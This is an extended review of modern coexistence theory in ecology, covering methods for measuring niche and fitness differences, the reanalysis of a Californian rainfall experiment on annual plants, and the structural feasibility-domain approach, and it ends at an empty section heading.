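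The four methods that gave conflicting results about resource supply in *Different measures of niche and fitness differences tell different tales* also disagreed about how plant traits affect niche and fitness differences in a field experiment. Pérez-Ramos, Matías and colleagues, in *Functional traits and phenotypic plasticity modulate species coexistence across contrasting climatic conditions*, had grown ten annual plant species under two climates and measured 19 traits. Depending on the method, ecologists using these data could disagree about whether a trait helps species coexist by separating their niches. Buche, Spaak and colleagues, in *Niche differences, not fitness differences, explain predicted coexistence across ecological groups*, likewise blame the number of methods for the difficulty of comparing different kinds of community.

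In a companion study, *The effect of non-linear competitive interactions on quantifying niche and fitness differences*, Spaak, Millet and colleagues (2023) examined one source of disagreement by comparing the 2020 definitions with the common practice of rewriting a model in Lotka–Volterra form and then applying Chesson's formulas. They used three models of resource competition and one of annual plants. The rewritten model matches the original when both species are at equilibrium together, but it can be far off when one species is absent, which is the situation ecologists use it to predict.

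A resource that runs out is enough to cause the problem. In MacArthur's model, let species 1 consume resource 1 at rate 1 and resource 2 at rate 0.5, and let species 2 do the reverse. The Lotka–Volterra form gives a niche difference of 0.2 at any supply and any mortality. Its formula allows resource levels to become negative. If we stop them at zero instead, the 2020 definitions give different answers:

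| Supply of resources 1 and 2 | Mortality | N, Lotka–Volterra form | N, full model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | both persist |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | both persist |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | species 1 excludes species 2 |

With high mortality there are few consumers, so neither resource runs out and the two methods agree. With low mortality, each species alone exhausts its preferred resource, and the niche difference in the full model is about a third as large. In the last row, either species alone exhausts resource 2, so both live on resource 1 and have no niche difference. Both methods predict the same outcome in every row, but for different reasons when a resource runs out.

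Spaak and colleagues found the same pattern in their resource models. In the Lotka–Volterra form, mortality and resource supply affect only the fitness difference, but in the full models, changing either could turn a priority effect into coexistence. A purely equalizing change can't do that, so these changes must be partly stabilizing. N also peaked at intermediate supply, because a single resource limits both species when resource 1 is very scarce or very plentiful.

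Some of the comparison favours the 2020 definitions because Spaak and De Laender designed them to give a niche difference of 0 when two species occupy the same niche. The argument from priority effects doesn't have this weakness, because it applies to any measure in which the niche difference is negative for a priority effect and positive for coexistence.

### Switching off one process at a time

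Another way to explain coexistence is to estimate how much each biological process contributes to a species' recovery from rarity, without calculating N and F. Ellner, Snyder and colleagues (2018) do this by simulation in *An Expanded Modern Coexistence Theory for Empirical Applications*. Chesson's scheme can already divide an invasion growth rate among mechanisms such as the storage effect, but a new study system often needs new formulas. The first field application to annual plants with variable germination needed a 17-page mathematical appendix. The formulas also assume that environmental fluctuations are small, although fluctuations matter most when they are large.

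Their main example is a laboratory experiment from 2005 in which two species of diatom, a kind of alga, competed for silicate. The species coexisted when the temperature varied between 12 and 24°C over 60 days, but not at any constant temperature. Ellner and colleagues simulate one species invading the other and record the silicate level and the temperature over time. From these records they calculate the invader's average growth rate in steps:

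1. Hold silicate and temperature at their averages.
2. Let only silicate vary, and note the change from step 1.
3. Let only temperature vary, and again note the change from step 1.
4. Let both vary, but shuffle the records so that they are unrelated, and note any effect beyond the sum of steps 2 and 3.
5. Restore the real timing. The remaining change is the storage effect, which comes from the link between temperature and competition for silicate.

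The baseline growth rate and the four changes add up exactly to the invader's average growth rate. Ellner and colleagues then divide up the resident's growth rate in the same way and subtract each term from the matching term for the invader, because a process can favour a rare species either by helping it or by harming the common one. The resident's average growth rate is zero, so the differences add up to the invasion growth rate.

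The silicate record always comes from the simulation with all processes operating. A new simulation at constant temperature would change the number of diatoms and how much silicate they leave, which would mix the direct effect of temperature with its indirect effects.

The method led them to correct one of their own conclusions. In 2016 they had found that the storage effect alone couldn't explain why the diatoms coexist, and inferred that relative nonlinearity, the only other fluctuation-dependent mechanism in Chesson's scheme, must be essential. "We were wrong", they write. Growth responds nonlinearly to temperature, so variation in temperature changes average growth even if silicate stays constant. The standard scheme has no separate term for this effect, which contributes strongly in the diatoms.

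The size of each contribution still depends on the starting point. Suppose a species declines at 0.10 when processes A and B are both switched off, grows at 0.02 with only A, declines at 0.04 with only B, and grows at 0.14 with both. Adding A when both are off raises the growth rate by 0.12, while removing A from the full system lowers it by 0.18. The 0.06 difference is the interaction between the processes, and no calculation can assign it to one of them. Ellner and colleagues report it as a separate term, and note that averages are a natural baseline but not the only possible one.

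### Is the choice of method arbitrary?

Each number in the last example still has a definite meaning. The species grows at 0.02 with process A alone, so A is enough for it to persist. Without A it declines at 0.04, so it could not persist without A. Neither number shows what would happen if the climate stopped fluctuating, which a conservationist might want to know. Predicting that requires letting the residents adjust, which Ellner and colleagues deliberately prevent.

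The table of identical species shows the same thing for niche and fitness differences. With ten species, every species has N = 0.5 and F = −0.8. In Chesson's community-wide scheme, every fitness difference is 0 and the stabilization, A, is 0.1, down from 0.5 with two species. The narrower margin therefore appears as a fitness difference in the first scheme and as weaker stabilization in Chesson's. F compares a species with all its competitors combined, so it is a sensible measure of how crowded the community is but a poor measure of whether any species is a better competitor than the rest. Here none is, so Chesson's zero is more useful for that question. An ecologist who reports only that "fitness differences increase with richness" leaves unclear whether the community is more crowded or its species differ more in competitive ability.

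Some methods are still unacceptable. A method that gives a niche difference of 0.2 to two species living on one resource measures niche differences incorrectly. Methods can also differ in how they separate niche from fitness differences without casting doubt on whether a species can invade, as long as each one reproduces the sign of the invasion growth rate.

But some of the choices are conventions. Spaak and De Laender's requirements fix N only at 0 and 1, and they chose a straight line between those points because it was simplest. The cube of N would also meet all their requirements. Using it would change the niche difference in the worked example from 0.37 to 0.05, but a matching change to the coexistence condition would leave every prediction the same. The sign of N and the ranking of species by N therefore mean more than its size, and whether one niche difference is twice another depends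 on the scale.

In the annual plant model, the choice of definitions matters more and is harder to settle. Spaak and colleagues found that the Lotka–Volterra form and the 2020 definitions give a niche difference of zero in the same cases, but seed survival is purely equalizing under the first and both stabilizing and equalizing under the second. The model doesn't describe what limits the plants, so we can't independently check which is right. Experimenters who want to know whether drier weather affects coexistence through seed survival would do better to report how it changes each species' invasion growth rate, which doesn't depend on the choice of definitions.

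## A rainfall experiment reanalysed, and what 84 empirical studies show

Van Dyke, Levine and Kraft (2022) ran a field experiment in California to test whether drier weather changes which plants can coexist. *Small rainfall changes drive substantial changes in plant coexistence* reported that 20% less rain changed the predicted outcome for 10 of 15 pairs of annual plants. Two critics later reanalysed the data, and the dispute is mostly about how much error in the competition coefficients such predictions can tolerate.

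### Six annual plants in wetter and drier plots

In autumn 2018 the experimenters sowed six species in 106 small plots at a reserve in Santa Barbara County. Each plot had single plants of all six species growing among one background species, which was sown at one of five densities, from none to about 150% of its natural density. They recorded the seed production of more than 1,600 of these single plants. From mid-February to June they kept most of the rain off every plot with plastic sheeting, then sprayed the collected water back onto half of the plots. The other half received 12.75 cm less water over the season. Because the year was wet, the drier plots were only 2.25 cm below the long-term average, while the others were 10.5 cm above it. The experiment therefore compares a wet year with a nearly average one.

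They fitted the Beverton–Holt model, the standard model of annual plants, in which each germinated plant of species i produces

Fi = λi / (1 + αii·gi·Ni + αij·gj·Nj)

seeds. Here λi is its seed output without competitors, N is the number of seeds in the soil and g is the share that germinate. Species i can invade species j if

(ηi − 1)/(ηj − 1) × αjj/αij > 1,

where η is the number of seeds a species produces without competitors for each seed it loses from the soil. The first ratio compares how well the two species do on their own. The second compares how strongly species j limits itself with how strongly it limits species i.

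With more rain, five pairs met the condition for coexistence. Four of these failed it in the drier plots, where six other pairs met it. Yet when the six species grew without competitors, only *Festuca microstachys* and *Uropappus lindleyi* produced fewer seeds in the drier plots, by 62% and 71%, while the other four produced about as many in both treatments. Van Dyke and colleagues therefore attributed most of the changes to altered competition. They also found that fitness differences changed more between species with dissimilar traits, and inferred that drier weather may disrupt diverse communities most.

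In August 2024, *Nature* published two comments on the paper. Terry (2024), in *Uncertain competition coefficients undermine inferences about coexistence*, kept the original model and examined how well the data determined its coefficients. Armitage (2024), in *To remain modern the coexistence program requires modern statistical rigour*, also tried other models. Van Dyke and colleagues replied to both in the same issue.

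### Which competition model to use

Armitage fitted seven models and scored each by its estimated ability to predict new data. Three scored better than the Beverton–Holt model. He preferred one that raises the denominator of the formula above to a power θ, fitted to each species. With this model, only four pairs were more likely than not to change outcome, and the original analysis had counted two of those as unchanged. Only two of the original ten changes therefore remained more likely than not. The link between traits and changes in fitness differences also disappeared.

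Van Dyke and colleagues object that the better-fitting model goes wrong at high densities. As people sow more seed, the total harvest normally levels off because the soil has limited resources. The total also levels off in the Beverton–Holt model, where N·λ/(1 + αN) approaches λ/α. If θ is below 1, as in all their fits of Armitage's model, the total instead grows without limit, roughly as N^(1−θ).

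This matters because the invasion calculation needs the abundance that each species reaches alone, which is far above any density in the experiment. For *Uropappus* in the drier plots, the Beverton–Holt model predicts 2,988 seeds in a circle of 10 cm radius, which would almost cover the ground. The other model, with θ unrestricted, predicts 2,949,299, enough to make a pile over a metre high. Armitage had restricted θ to avoid such results, and his version predicts 9,159.

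The objection is decisive against the unrestricted model but weaker against Armitage's version, which predicts about three times as many *Uropappus* seeds as Beverton–Holt. Armitage had already conceded that nobody knows which equilibria are more realistic, because nobody sowed plants at those densities. Van Dyke and colleagues concede that their own Beverton–Holt model also needs an uncomfortable amount of extrapolation, but two earlier studies support it. A 2009 study at the same site compared the same seven models and favoured Beverton–Holt. In a 2014 study, the model's predictions for nine species pairs matched the results of a separate experiment, although only one of the nine pairs coexisted.

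### Did competition change more than seed production?

To find out why outcomes changed, Van Dyke and colleagues calculated how much each of the two ratios in the invasion condition differed between treatments. The competition ratio changed more (P = 0.044).

Terry suspected that this was an effect of noise. The model has 84 parameters, which leaves fewer than 20 plants per parameter, and only nine plants informed one competition coefficient. Relative to their size, the errors in the competition coefficients were more than twice as large as those in seed output. Because the comparison ignored the direction of each change, errors couldn't cancel out, and the noisier ratio would appear to change more even if rainfall had no effect. Terry simulated 1,000 datasets with no effect of rainfall and ran the original analysis on them. The analysis found that competition had changed significantly more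 in 48% of them, compared with about 5% for a sound test. After he subtracted the change expected from noise, the original result was no longer significant (P = 0.306).

Van Dyke and colleagues accept that unequal errors can produce this pattern, but say Terry treated the errors in the real and simulated data inconsistently. In their own comparison with his simulations, the competition ratio changed by 3.77 standard deviations more than noise would predict, and the ratio for growth without competitors by 2.66. The gap between the two changes was barely significant (P = 0.049). When they repeated Terry's subtraction with what they consider consistent errors, P was 0.054, which they also call significant. These figures support the claim that rainfall altered competition, but don't firmly support the original claim that it altered competition more than it altered growth without competitors.

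Terry had also asked whether the data justify separate competition coefficients for each treatment. By a criterion that penalises extra parameters, the data clearly justified them for only one species, *Plantago erecta*. The reply points out that in his models either all six of a species' competition coefficients change with rainfall or none do, although a change in one could be enough to alter coexistence. Testing every combination of the seven parameters would require 128 models per species.

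Adler and colleagues give this argument some support from their own work. Chu and Adler had left year-to-year variation in competition out of their grassland model because the simpler model scored better. They later realised that the storage effect can't operate without this variation, so by choosing the simpler model they had in effect assumed a storage effect of zero. They now recommend fitting the fuller model and carrying its uncertainty through to the result. Jonathan Levine co-wrote both the rainfall study and the review, so this support isn't independent.

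Newer work also points to competition. *Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition* (Journal of Ecology Blog, 2026) describes five pairs of plant species that coexist when rainfall varies. Four of the five pairs no longer coexisted when fluctuations in competition were removed, while removing fluctuations in each species' direct response to rain changed none of the outcomes. These results concern variation between years, so they don't confirm the effect of a single drier season in California.

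### How many of the ten changes hold up

The original paper estimated error by bootstrapping, refitting the model to 1,000 random resamples of the data. It reported error bars but classified each pair by its median values, so a pair just inside the boundary of coexistence counted as coexisting, however uncertain its position.

Terry used the same 1,000 refits to calculate the probability of each outcome. Across the ten pairs, the specific change reported in the paper had a probability of 49% to 71%, with a mean of 62%. Van Dyke and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a pair coexists in exactly one of the two treatments, and found it was at least 50% for all ten pairs.

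| Analysis | Measure of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van Dyke and colleagues, original paper | median prediction differs between treatments | 10 of 15 pairs |
| Terry, original model | probability of the reported change | mean of 62% for the ten pairs |
| Armitage, preferred model | probability of a change above 50% | 4 of 15 pairs, including two of the original ten |
| Reply, original model | probability that only one treatment allows coexistence | at least 50% for the ten pairs |

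The reply argues that it would be unreasonable to require a probability of 95%, or even 51%, before calling a change substantial. A pair exactly on the boundary has a 50% chance of coexisting, so its probability of a different outcome in the other treatment can never exceed 50%, whatever rainfall does. But by the same arithmetic, that probability can't fall below 50% either, so a pair on the boundary in both treatments would reach 50% even if rainfall had no effect. Armitage's measure counts only the likelier direction of change and would give this pair 25%, so the two sides' percentages aren't directly comparable. Reporting the probability of coexistence in each treatment would be clearer.

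Armitage also used the original model to test whether the data favoured a definite outcome over a position exactly on the boundary. The data favoured a definite outcome for only 9 of the 30 predictions (15 pairs in two treatments). The test is demanding because he allowed a wide range of possible positions in advance, which favours the boundary. If a prediction had a standard error of 0.2 on his scale and a 90% chance of lying on one side, the test would still favour the boundary by more than two to one.

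The best evidence that rainfall mattered comes from Terry's simulations without a rainfall effect, in which pairs changed their best-fit outcome 22.9% of the time on average. Van Dyke and colleagues compare this with an average of 52% across all 15 pairs in their bootstrap refits, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. The closest equivalent to Terry's figure is the original result of 10 pairs in 15, or 67%, which is even further from 22.9%. So if the Beverton–Holt model is adequate, the drier treatment probably did change some outcomes. The data are much less clear about which pairs changed, which a conservationist would need to know.

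### Few studies check their models against new data

All these predictions come from one growing season at one site. Nobody in the exchange reports growing the pairs together for long enough to see which species persisted. Adler and colleagues found that this is typical. They screened 1,230 search results and found 84 studies that had applied modern coexistence theory to real communities, including laboratory ones. Of these, 61 measured niche and fitness differences, 24 estimated the contributions of particular mechanisms, and some did both.

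| Studies that fitted a model | No validation | Checked against the data used for fitting | Checked against independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 49 | 9 | 6 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Niche and fitness differences | 37 | 2 | 4 |

Adler and colleagues include many of their own papers in this criticism. They write that without such checks they don't know "how much faith to put in the numerical results". The invasion test makes the problem worse because it relies on a model's predictions for very rare species and for residents at densities that researchers may never have observed, as with *Uropappus*.

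Model predictions can be checked against independent data. Hart and colleagues (2019) fitted a model to short competition experiments, and its predicted abundances agreed well with the results of longer experiments. For slow-growing species, Adler and colleagues suggest removing a competitor from a long-term plot and testing whether the model predicts how the remaining species respond.

They still think ecologists have learned several things. The storage effect increased invasion growth rates in 69% of 94 estimates from eight studies, and mechanisms that don't depend on fluctuations did so in 79% of 62 estimates. Relative nonlinearity did so in 49% of estimates, so it was about as likely to hinder coexistence as to help it. Adler and colleagues call the evidence for the first two "solid". That is generous for the storage effect, because its 95% confidence interval (49% to 84%) just includes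 the 50% that sampling error alone would produce.

Many studies of niche and fitness differences have found that evolutionary distance predicts fitness differences better than it predicts niche differences, so distant relatives don't reliably have more distinct niches. This challenges Darwin's proposal that close relatives compete most intensely because they are alike. Soil microbes can stabilize plant communities by harming whichever plant is common, as ecologists expected, but they often favour one competitor so strongly that it excludes the other.

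Results varied widely in the nine studies of water availability, including the Californian one, both between studies and between species pairs within a study, so the theory has produced no general rule about how drought affects coexistence. The 84 studies also cover a narrow range of habitats, with 41 on grassland or herbaceous plants, 33 of which concern annuals. Adler and colleagues suspect that the strongest stabilizing mechanism in many communities is that species build up where conditions suit them, but they found no study that had measured it.

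Adler and colleagues argue that the lack of validation matters less for comparisons than for forecasts. A study of how soil microbes affect competition may estimate the microbes' contribution correctly even if its model can't predict which species will survive in a particular field. The argument is reasonable if the model's errors are similar across the conditions being compared. The rainfall dispute shows that a comparison can go wrong when one quantity is noisier than another.

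### Niche differences in 953 pairs

Buche and colleagues combined results from 29 datasets to ask whether coexisting species pairs have larger niche differences, smaller fitness differences or both. The 953 pairs included phytoplankton, bacteria and yeast, and annual and perennial plants. They recalculated both differences, N and F, with Spaak and De Laender's definitions, rescaling F so that a larger value means a greater competitive disadvantage and a species persists when N exceeds F. For 234 pairs the original studies hadn't reported enough information, so they used random estimates consistent with the known growth rates.

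| Median value | Pairs predicted to coexist | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Niche difference N | 0.864 | 0.019 |
| Fitness difference F | 0.362 | 0.411 |

The gap in N is very large, but the gap in F is small and not statistically significant (P = 0.074). About 80% of the data fell into two clusters, one with N near 0 and one with N near 1. The clusters did not differ clearly between kinds of organism, or between field and laboratory studies. Buche and colleagues conclude that niche differences, not fitness differences, drive predicted coexistence. They suggest that evolution may push competitors towards one extreme or the other, or that species form groups of near-identical competitors separated by wide gaps.

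Buche and colleagues predicted coexistence from calculated values of N and F. They classified a pair as coexisting if N exceeded F for the weaker competitor, and didn't observe whether the pair persisted. Pairs classified this way must on average have a larger N, a smaller F or both. In the data, N separates these pairs from the rest and F hardly does, which would not have happened if most niche differences had been similar and fitness differences had varied widely. This finding describes the range of values that ecologists have measured, but it can't show that pairs with a large N persist in nature.

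Measurement errors can also strengthen the pattern. If a study underestimates competition between two species, it overestimates N, which moves the pair towards the high cluster and makes the study more likely to predict coexistence. Adler and colleagues describe a common source of such errors, which is that mistakes in counting neighbours can make competition within a species look stronger than it is and competition between species look weaker. This is mainly a problem for observational studies, which supplied most of the data on perennial plants. Careful experiments largely avoid it and still produced the two clusters, so these mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

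Buche and colleagues acknowledge that most of their species already live near each other, which probably favours large niche differences because pairs without them may have disappeared. They also doubt that the result extends to larger communities, where fitness differences tend to grow as species are added. They can't check this with their data, because nearly all the experiments they collected tested species two at a time.

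## Annual plants: measuring the range of conditions that allow coexistence

A Lotka–Volterra model needs only pairwise competition coefficients, so ecologists who have measured competition between most pairs in a set of species can use it to make predictions about larger groups. Such measurements exist for 18 annual plants on Californian serpentine soil. In *A structural approach for understanding multispecies coexistence*, Saavedra, Rohr and colleagues (2017) used them to try out a method that needs no resident community or rare invader. They held the competition coefficients fixed and asked which intrinsic growth rates would give every species a positive abundance. If many growth rates would, the community can persist in many environments.

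### The feasibility domain

When a Lotka–Volterra community is at equilibrium, every species has stopped growing. In absolute coefficients this means

ri = αi1·N1 + αi2·N2 + … + αiS·NS

for each of the S species. Ecologists usually start with the growth rates and solve for the abundances. Saavedra and colleagues work in the other direction. Choose any positive values for N1, N2 and so on, and the equations give the growth rates that would produce them. All the growth rates that one can reach in this way make up the feasibility domain.

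Suppose two species limit themselves with strength 1 and each other with strength 0.5. Each unit of species 1 then lowers its own growth rate by 1 and its competitor's by 0.5. On a plot with r1 on the horizontal axis and r2 on the vertical axis, this is an arrow from the origin to (1, 0.5), and a unit of species 2 is an arrow to (0.5, 1). Sums of positive multiples of the two arrows reach every point between their directions and no others. The arrows lie 27° and 63° above the horizontal, so the domain is a wedge about 37° wide, out of the 90° that positive growth rates cover. Inside the wedge, r2/r1 is between 0.5 and 2, the same range that the coexistence inequality in absolute coefficients gives.

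With three species there are three arrows, and the domain is a three-sided cone with its tip at the origin. With S species the cone has S sides. *The geometry of coexistence in large ecosystems* (2015) points out that the domain depends only on the directions of the arrows. Counting a plant in dozens instead of single individuals only lengthens its arrow, so the domain stays the same.

The geometry is useful because the algebra becomes difficult with three species. For two species, we can write an upper and a lower limit for r1/r2. With three, the limits for each pair's ratio depend on the third species' r. For example, if each species limits the others half as strongly as it limits itself and r2 is 1, then r1 must lie between 0.67 and 2 when r3 is 1, but between 0.57 and 1.1 when r3 is 0.7.

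The method works for any model whose equilibrium abundances solve linear equations like the one above. This includes the standard model of annual plants, where ηi − 1, which the rainfall study used to compare how well species do on their own, takes the place of ri. The method doesn't work for models with Allee effects, because their growth rates are not linear in abundance.

### Two numbers that describe the cone

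The structural niche difference, Ω, is the size of the cone. For two species it is an angle, and for three it is a solid angle, the area that the cone cuts out of a sphere of radius 1 centred on the cone's tip. Saavedra and colleagues divide this size by the value for the whole region of positive growth rates, so Ω is 1 when species don't affect each other. Ω is then the probability that all the species have positive equilibrium abundances if we pick a direction for the growth rates at random, with every positive direction equally likely.

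For two species the formula is

Ω = (2/π) · arcsin( (α11·α22 − α12·α21) / ( √(α11² + α21²) · √(α12² + α22²) ) ),

which gives 0.41 in the example, or 37° out of 90°. Adding a third species with the same coefficients reduces Ω to about 0.10.

These values depend on how growth rates are chosen at random. Yuri Svirezhev and Dmitrii Logofet, who developed a similar measure in 1983, scaled the growth rates to add up to 1 and treated all such combinations as equally likely. Their rule gives 0.33 for the pair and 0.06 for the trio. The same growth rates are feasible under both rules, but a value of Ω means little unless the rule used to calculate it is known.

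The structural fitness difference, θ, is the angle between a community's actual growth rates and the centre of the cone. To find the centre, one shrinks or stretches every arrow to length 1 and averages them. For two species, the equilibrium is feasible exactly when

θ < 45° × Ω.

With growth rates of 1 and 0.6, the example pair has a θ of 14.0°, below its limit of 18.4°, so both species persist. For three or more species, no single limit on θ determines whether all of them persist, because the cone isn't round and its edge is nearer the centre in some directions than in others. In the trio, growth rates of 1, 1 and 0.6 give a θ of 12.3°, and the third species is lost. Growth rates of 1, 0.6 and 0.6 give a larger θ of 14.4°, but all three species persist.

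### When every pair coexists but the trio doesn't

The trio with growth rates of 1, 1 and 0.6 cannot coexist, although each pair can. A species needs a growth rate above 0.5 to coexist with one competitor whose growth rate is 1, and all three species meet that condition. But species 1 and 2 together settle at abundances of 0.67 each, and their combined effect is to reduce species 3's growth rate by 0.67. Species 3 would therefore need a growth rate above 0.67 to join them.

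To measure how often this happens, Saavedra and colleagues compare the community's cone with the region of growth rates where each pair would coexist on its own. In this example, all three pairs coexist in about 16% of the positive directions, and the trio coexists in about 10%. The trio's cone lies inside the pairs' region, so the trio loses a species in more than a third of the directions where every pair coexists.

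They summarise the comparison in two numbers. The community-pair differential, here about −0.06, is Ω minus the size of the pairs' region. A negative value means coexistence is harder for the whole community than for its pairs. The community-pair overlap, here 1, is the share of the community's cone that lies inside the pairs' region.

Both numbers can come out very differently. One of the matrices in the paper is a rock–paper–scissors community:

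| | Effect of species 1 | Effect of species 2 | Effect of species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On species 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| On species 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| On species 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1 |

No growth rates allow all three pairs to coexist. Species 1 must grow more than 1.5 times as fast as species 2 to survive alongside it, and species 3 must grow more than 1.6 times as fast as species 1. Species 3 would then grow more than 2.4 times as fast as species 2, and species 2 can't survive alongside species 3 if that ratio exceeds about 1.7. Yet the trio's cone covers about 18% of the positive directions. At its centre, each species excludes one of the others when only those two compete, but all three persist together. The differential is +0.18 and the overlap is 0.

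For a trio, the original invasion test works only where the cone and the pairs' region overlap, because elsewhere at least one pair of residents can't coexist. The test never works in the rock–paper–scissors community, even though the feasibility domain there is larger than in the community where the test always works.

### Why positive abundances are not enough

In these models, feasibility is necessary but not sufficient for permanent coexistence. If the two species in the earlier example still limit themselves with strength 1 but limit each other with strength 2 instead of 0.5, the arrows point to (1, 2) and (2, 1). These are the same directions as before, so the cone is identical. With growth rates of 1, the equilibrium abundances are 0.33 each instead of 0.67. But this equilibrium is unstable and the pair has a priority effect, so someone who only checked for positive abundances would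 mistake it for coexistence.

For two species the remedy is simple, because a feasible equilibrium is stable whenever the niche overlap is below 1, whatever the growth rates.

With three species, the stability of the equilibrium can depend on the growth rates. In the trio from Barabás and colleagues, the equilibrium is weakly stable when species 2 has a growth rate of 0.61. At 0.62 all three equilibrium abundances are still positive, but the equilibrium is unstable. Both sets of growth rates lie in the same cone.

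Saavedra and colleagues review two conditions on the coefficients alone that ensure every equilibrium in the cone is stable. If the matrix of coefficients is D-stable, every feasible equilibrium is locally stable, meaning the community recovers from small disturbances. If the matrix is Volterra-dissipative, every feasible equilibrium is globally stable, so the community reaches it from any starting mixture that includes all the species. Every Volterra-dissipative matrix is also D-stable.

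To check whether a matrix is Volterra-dissipative, look for a positive weight di for each species such that the sum of

di·zi·αij·zj

over all i and j is positive for every choice of the numbers z, apart from all zeros. Suitable weights can be hard to find, but equal weights are often enough. With them, the pair that competes with strength 0.5 gives z1² + z1·z2 + z2², which is always positive. The pair that competes with strength 2 gives z1² + 4·z1·z2 + z2², which is −2 when z1 is 1 and z2 is −1.

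In the symmetric rock–paper–scissors model with competition strengths x and y, equal weights pass the test exactly when x + y is less than 2. May and Leonard gave the same condition for the equilibrium at equal growth rates, and the test extends it to every set of growth rates in the cone. Coefficients derived from niche overlap along a line of resources, as in MacArthur's model, always pass.

A community of three or more species that fails these tests may still persist, oscillating around an unstable equilibrium. The tests are also harder to apply outside the Lotka–Volterra model. For the annual plant model, simulations suggest that the same conditions give global stability, but nobody has proved it for more than two species.

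Ranjan, Koffel and Klausmeier (2024), in *The three-species problem*, see the loss of information about stability as a trade-off for a method that scales to large communities. They combine the two approaches for three competitors and find that pairwise niche overlaps and fitness differences don't fully determine the outcome, which also depends on a quantity they call cyclic asymmetry. This quantity underlies rock–paper–scissors competition, and its effect on stability depends on how much the niches overlap.

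Communities with the same niche differences and the same sizes of fitness differences can have different outcomes, depending on which species is the stronger competitor in each pair. Suppose three species each have a growth rate of 1, and in each pair one species harms the other with strength 1.3 and is harmed with strength 0.5. If the pairs form a loop, with each species the stronger competitor against one other, all three persist. If they form a hierarchy, the top species excludes the other two.

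### Eighteen annual plants

The data come from a field experiment that Kraft, Godoy and Levine (2015) describe in *Plant functional traits and the multidimensional nature of species coexistence*. Between October 2011 and July 2012, at the University of California's Sedgwick Reserve, they grew 18 annual species common there, from ten plant families. They sowed each species as a background in eight plots, two at each of four densities from 2 to 16 grams of seed per square metre, and grew single plants of every species among each background. Ten more plots had no background.

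The experimenters recorded how many seeds germinated, how many ungerminated seeds survived in the soil, and how many seeds each plant produced. They estimated each competition coefficient from how steeply a species' seed production fell as the density of a given neighbour rose. They had enough data to fit the model for 102 of the 153 possible pairs, and predicted coexistence for 12.

Feasible equilibria were rarer in larger groups of species. In *Intransitivity is infrequent and fails to promote annual plant coexistence*, Godoy, Stouffer and colleagues (2017) solved the fitted model for all 261,972 possible sets of 3 to 18 species. At the measured growth rates, only 13 sets had a feasible equilibrium. Ten were triplets, out of 816, and three were sets of four. Four of the triplet equilibria were also locally stable, and the other nine feasible equilibria were unstable.

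Rock–paper–scissors loops contributed little to coexistence. They occurred in 15–19% of triplets, depending on the criterion for dominance within a pair, and in only one of the four stable triplets. When Godoy and colleagues rescaled the coefficients to give every pair a niche overlap of 1, no set of three or more species was feasible.

Saavedra and colleagues asked what growth rates each group would need, whatever its growth rates actually were. They kept the groups with D-stable coefficients, 138 triplets and 81 sets of four, and compared each group's cone with the region in which all its pairs coexist:

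| Position of the community's cone | Triplets | Sets of four |
|---|---|---|
| entirely inside the pairs' region | 8% | 0% |
| partly inside | 80% | 63% |
| entirely outside | 13% | 37% |

The cone and the pairs' region were usually of similar size, so the community-pair differential was close to zero. Interactions among three or four species made coexistence harder in some groups and easier in slightly more. They had a stronger effect on the overlap, which was above 0.9 in only about 15% of triplets and fewer than 5% of sets of four, and its most common value was near zero. The growth rates that let the whole group persist therefore often differed from those that let every pair persist. Including groups that weren't D-stable gave similar results.

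These percentages don't mean that indirect effects maintain diversity in the field, because the plants' measured growth rates almost always fell outside the feasibility domain. Nearly any set of competition coefficients has such a domain, since one can always choose positive abundances and calculate the matching growth rates. Competitive ability was very uneven, with pairwise fitness differences ranging from 1.03 to about 65,000. Kraft and colleagues found that the traits associated with these differences worked mainly through seed production without competitors.

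It is also odd that the model allows at most four of these species to share an equilibrium when all 18 are common in the same reserve. Randomly shuffling the coefficients among the species produced more coexistence than the real arrangement did. Godoy and colleagues attribute the lack of predicted coexistence partly to measuring everything in one year in a fairly uniform plot, the limitation Barabás and colleagues also pointed to. Like the earlier analyses of pairwise data, both studies assume that a third species never changes how strongly two others compete. Neither study grew the predicted groups together.

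Later researchers have used the feasibility domain for different reasons. *The spatial configuration of biotic interactions shapes coexistence-area relationships* uses it to predict persistence for every combination of two or more species in each plot and year of another annual plant community. *Evolution in Response to an Abiotic Stress Shapes Species Coexistence* uses it because many of the species' effects on each other were weakly positive, which Chesson's pairwise formulas can't handle. The researchers also recalculated the edges of the domain from the upper and lower ends of their estimates, which gave the widest and narrowest conditions for coexistence consistent with the data. The 2017 analysis of the serpentine plants had instead treated the fitted coefficients as exact.

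### How the cone relates to niche overlap and the fitness ratio

For two Lotka–Volterra competitors, the structural approach and Chesson's inequality always agree about whether both species persist. They start from the same limits on r1/r2. Chesson's version multiplies everything by a factor that makes the limits symmetric around 1, and so turns r1/r2 into the fitness ratio:

κ1/κ2 = (r1/r2) · √( α21·α22 / (α11·α12) ).

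The factor under the root describes how unequally competition affects the two species. Saavedra and colleagues leave it out, so in their scheme an imbalance in competition moves the cone, and can narrow it, without changing the growth rates. Three pairs show the difference:

| Pair | Range of r2/r1 that allows coexistence | Niche overlap ρ | Width of the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| both limit themselves with 1 and each other with 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 | 37° |
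| the same, but species 1 is four times as sensitive to both species | 0.125 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 19° |
| both limit themselves with 1, species 1 harms species 2 with 3, and species 2 does no harm | above 3 | 0 | 18° |

In the first two pairs, the upper limit is four times the lower one. Chesson's overlap depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both pairs. The cone is narrower in the second pair because, for a given ratio, the angle is smaller when one species must grow much faster than the other. Rescaling each species' coefficients to remove this imbalance makes the two cones equally wide, at 90° − 2·arctan(ρ), so Ω and ρ then determine each other.

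Chesson's version removes the imbalance, so it identifies which species would win if their niches overlapped completely, which the cone can't do. But it fails in the last row of the table. The niche difference there is 1, the highest possible value for competitors, however badly species 1 harms species 2, and the fitness ratio requires dividing by zero. The cone covers a fifth of the positive growth rates in that row, which is more informative. The cone also keeps the same units for any number of species, so one can compare a trio with its pairs, which Chesson's method doesn't allow because it rescales each pair separately.

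### Separating growth rates from competition

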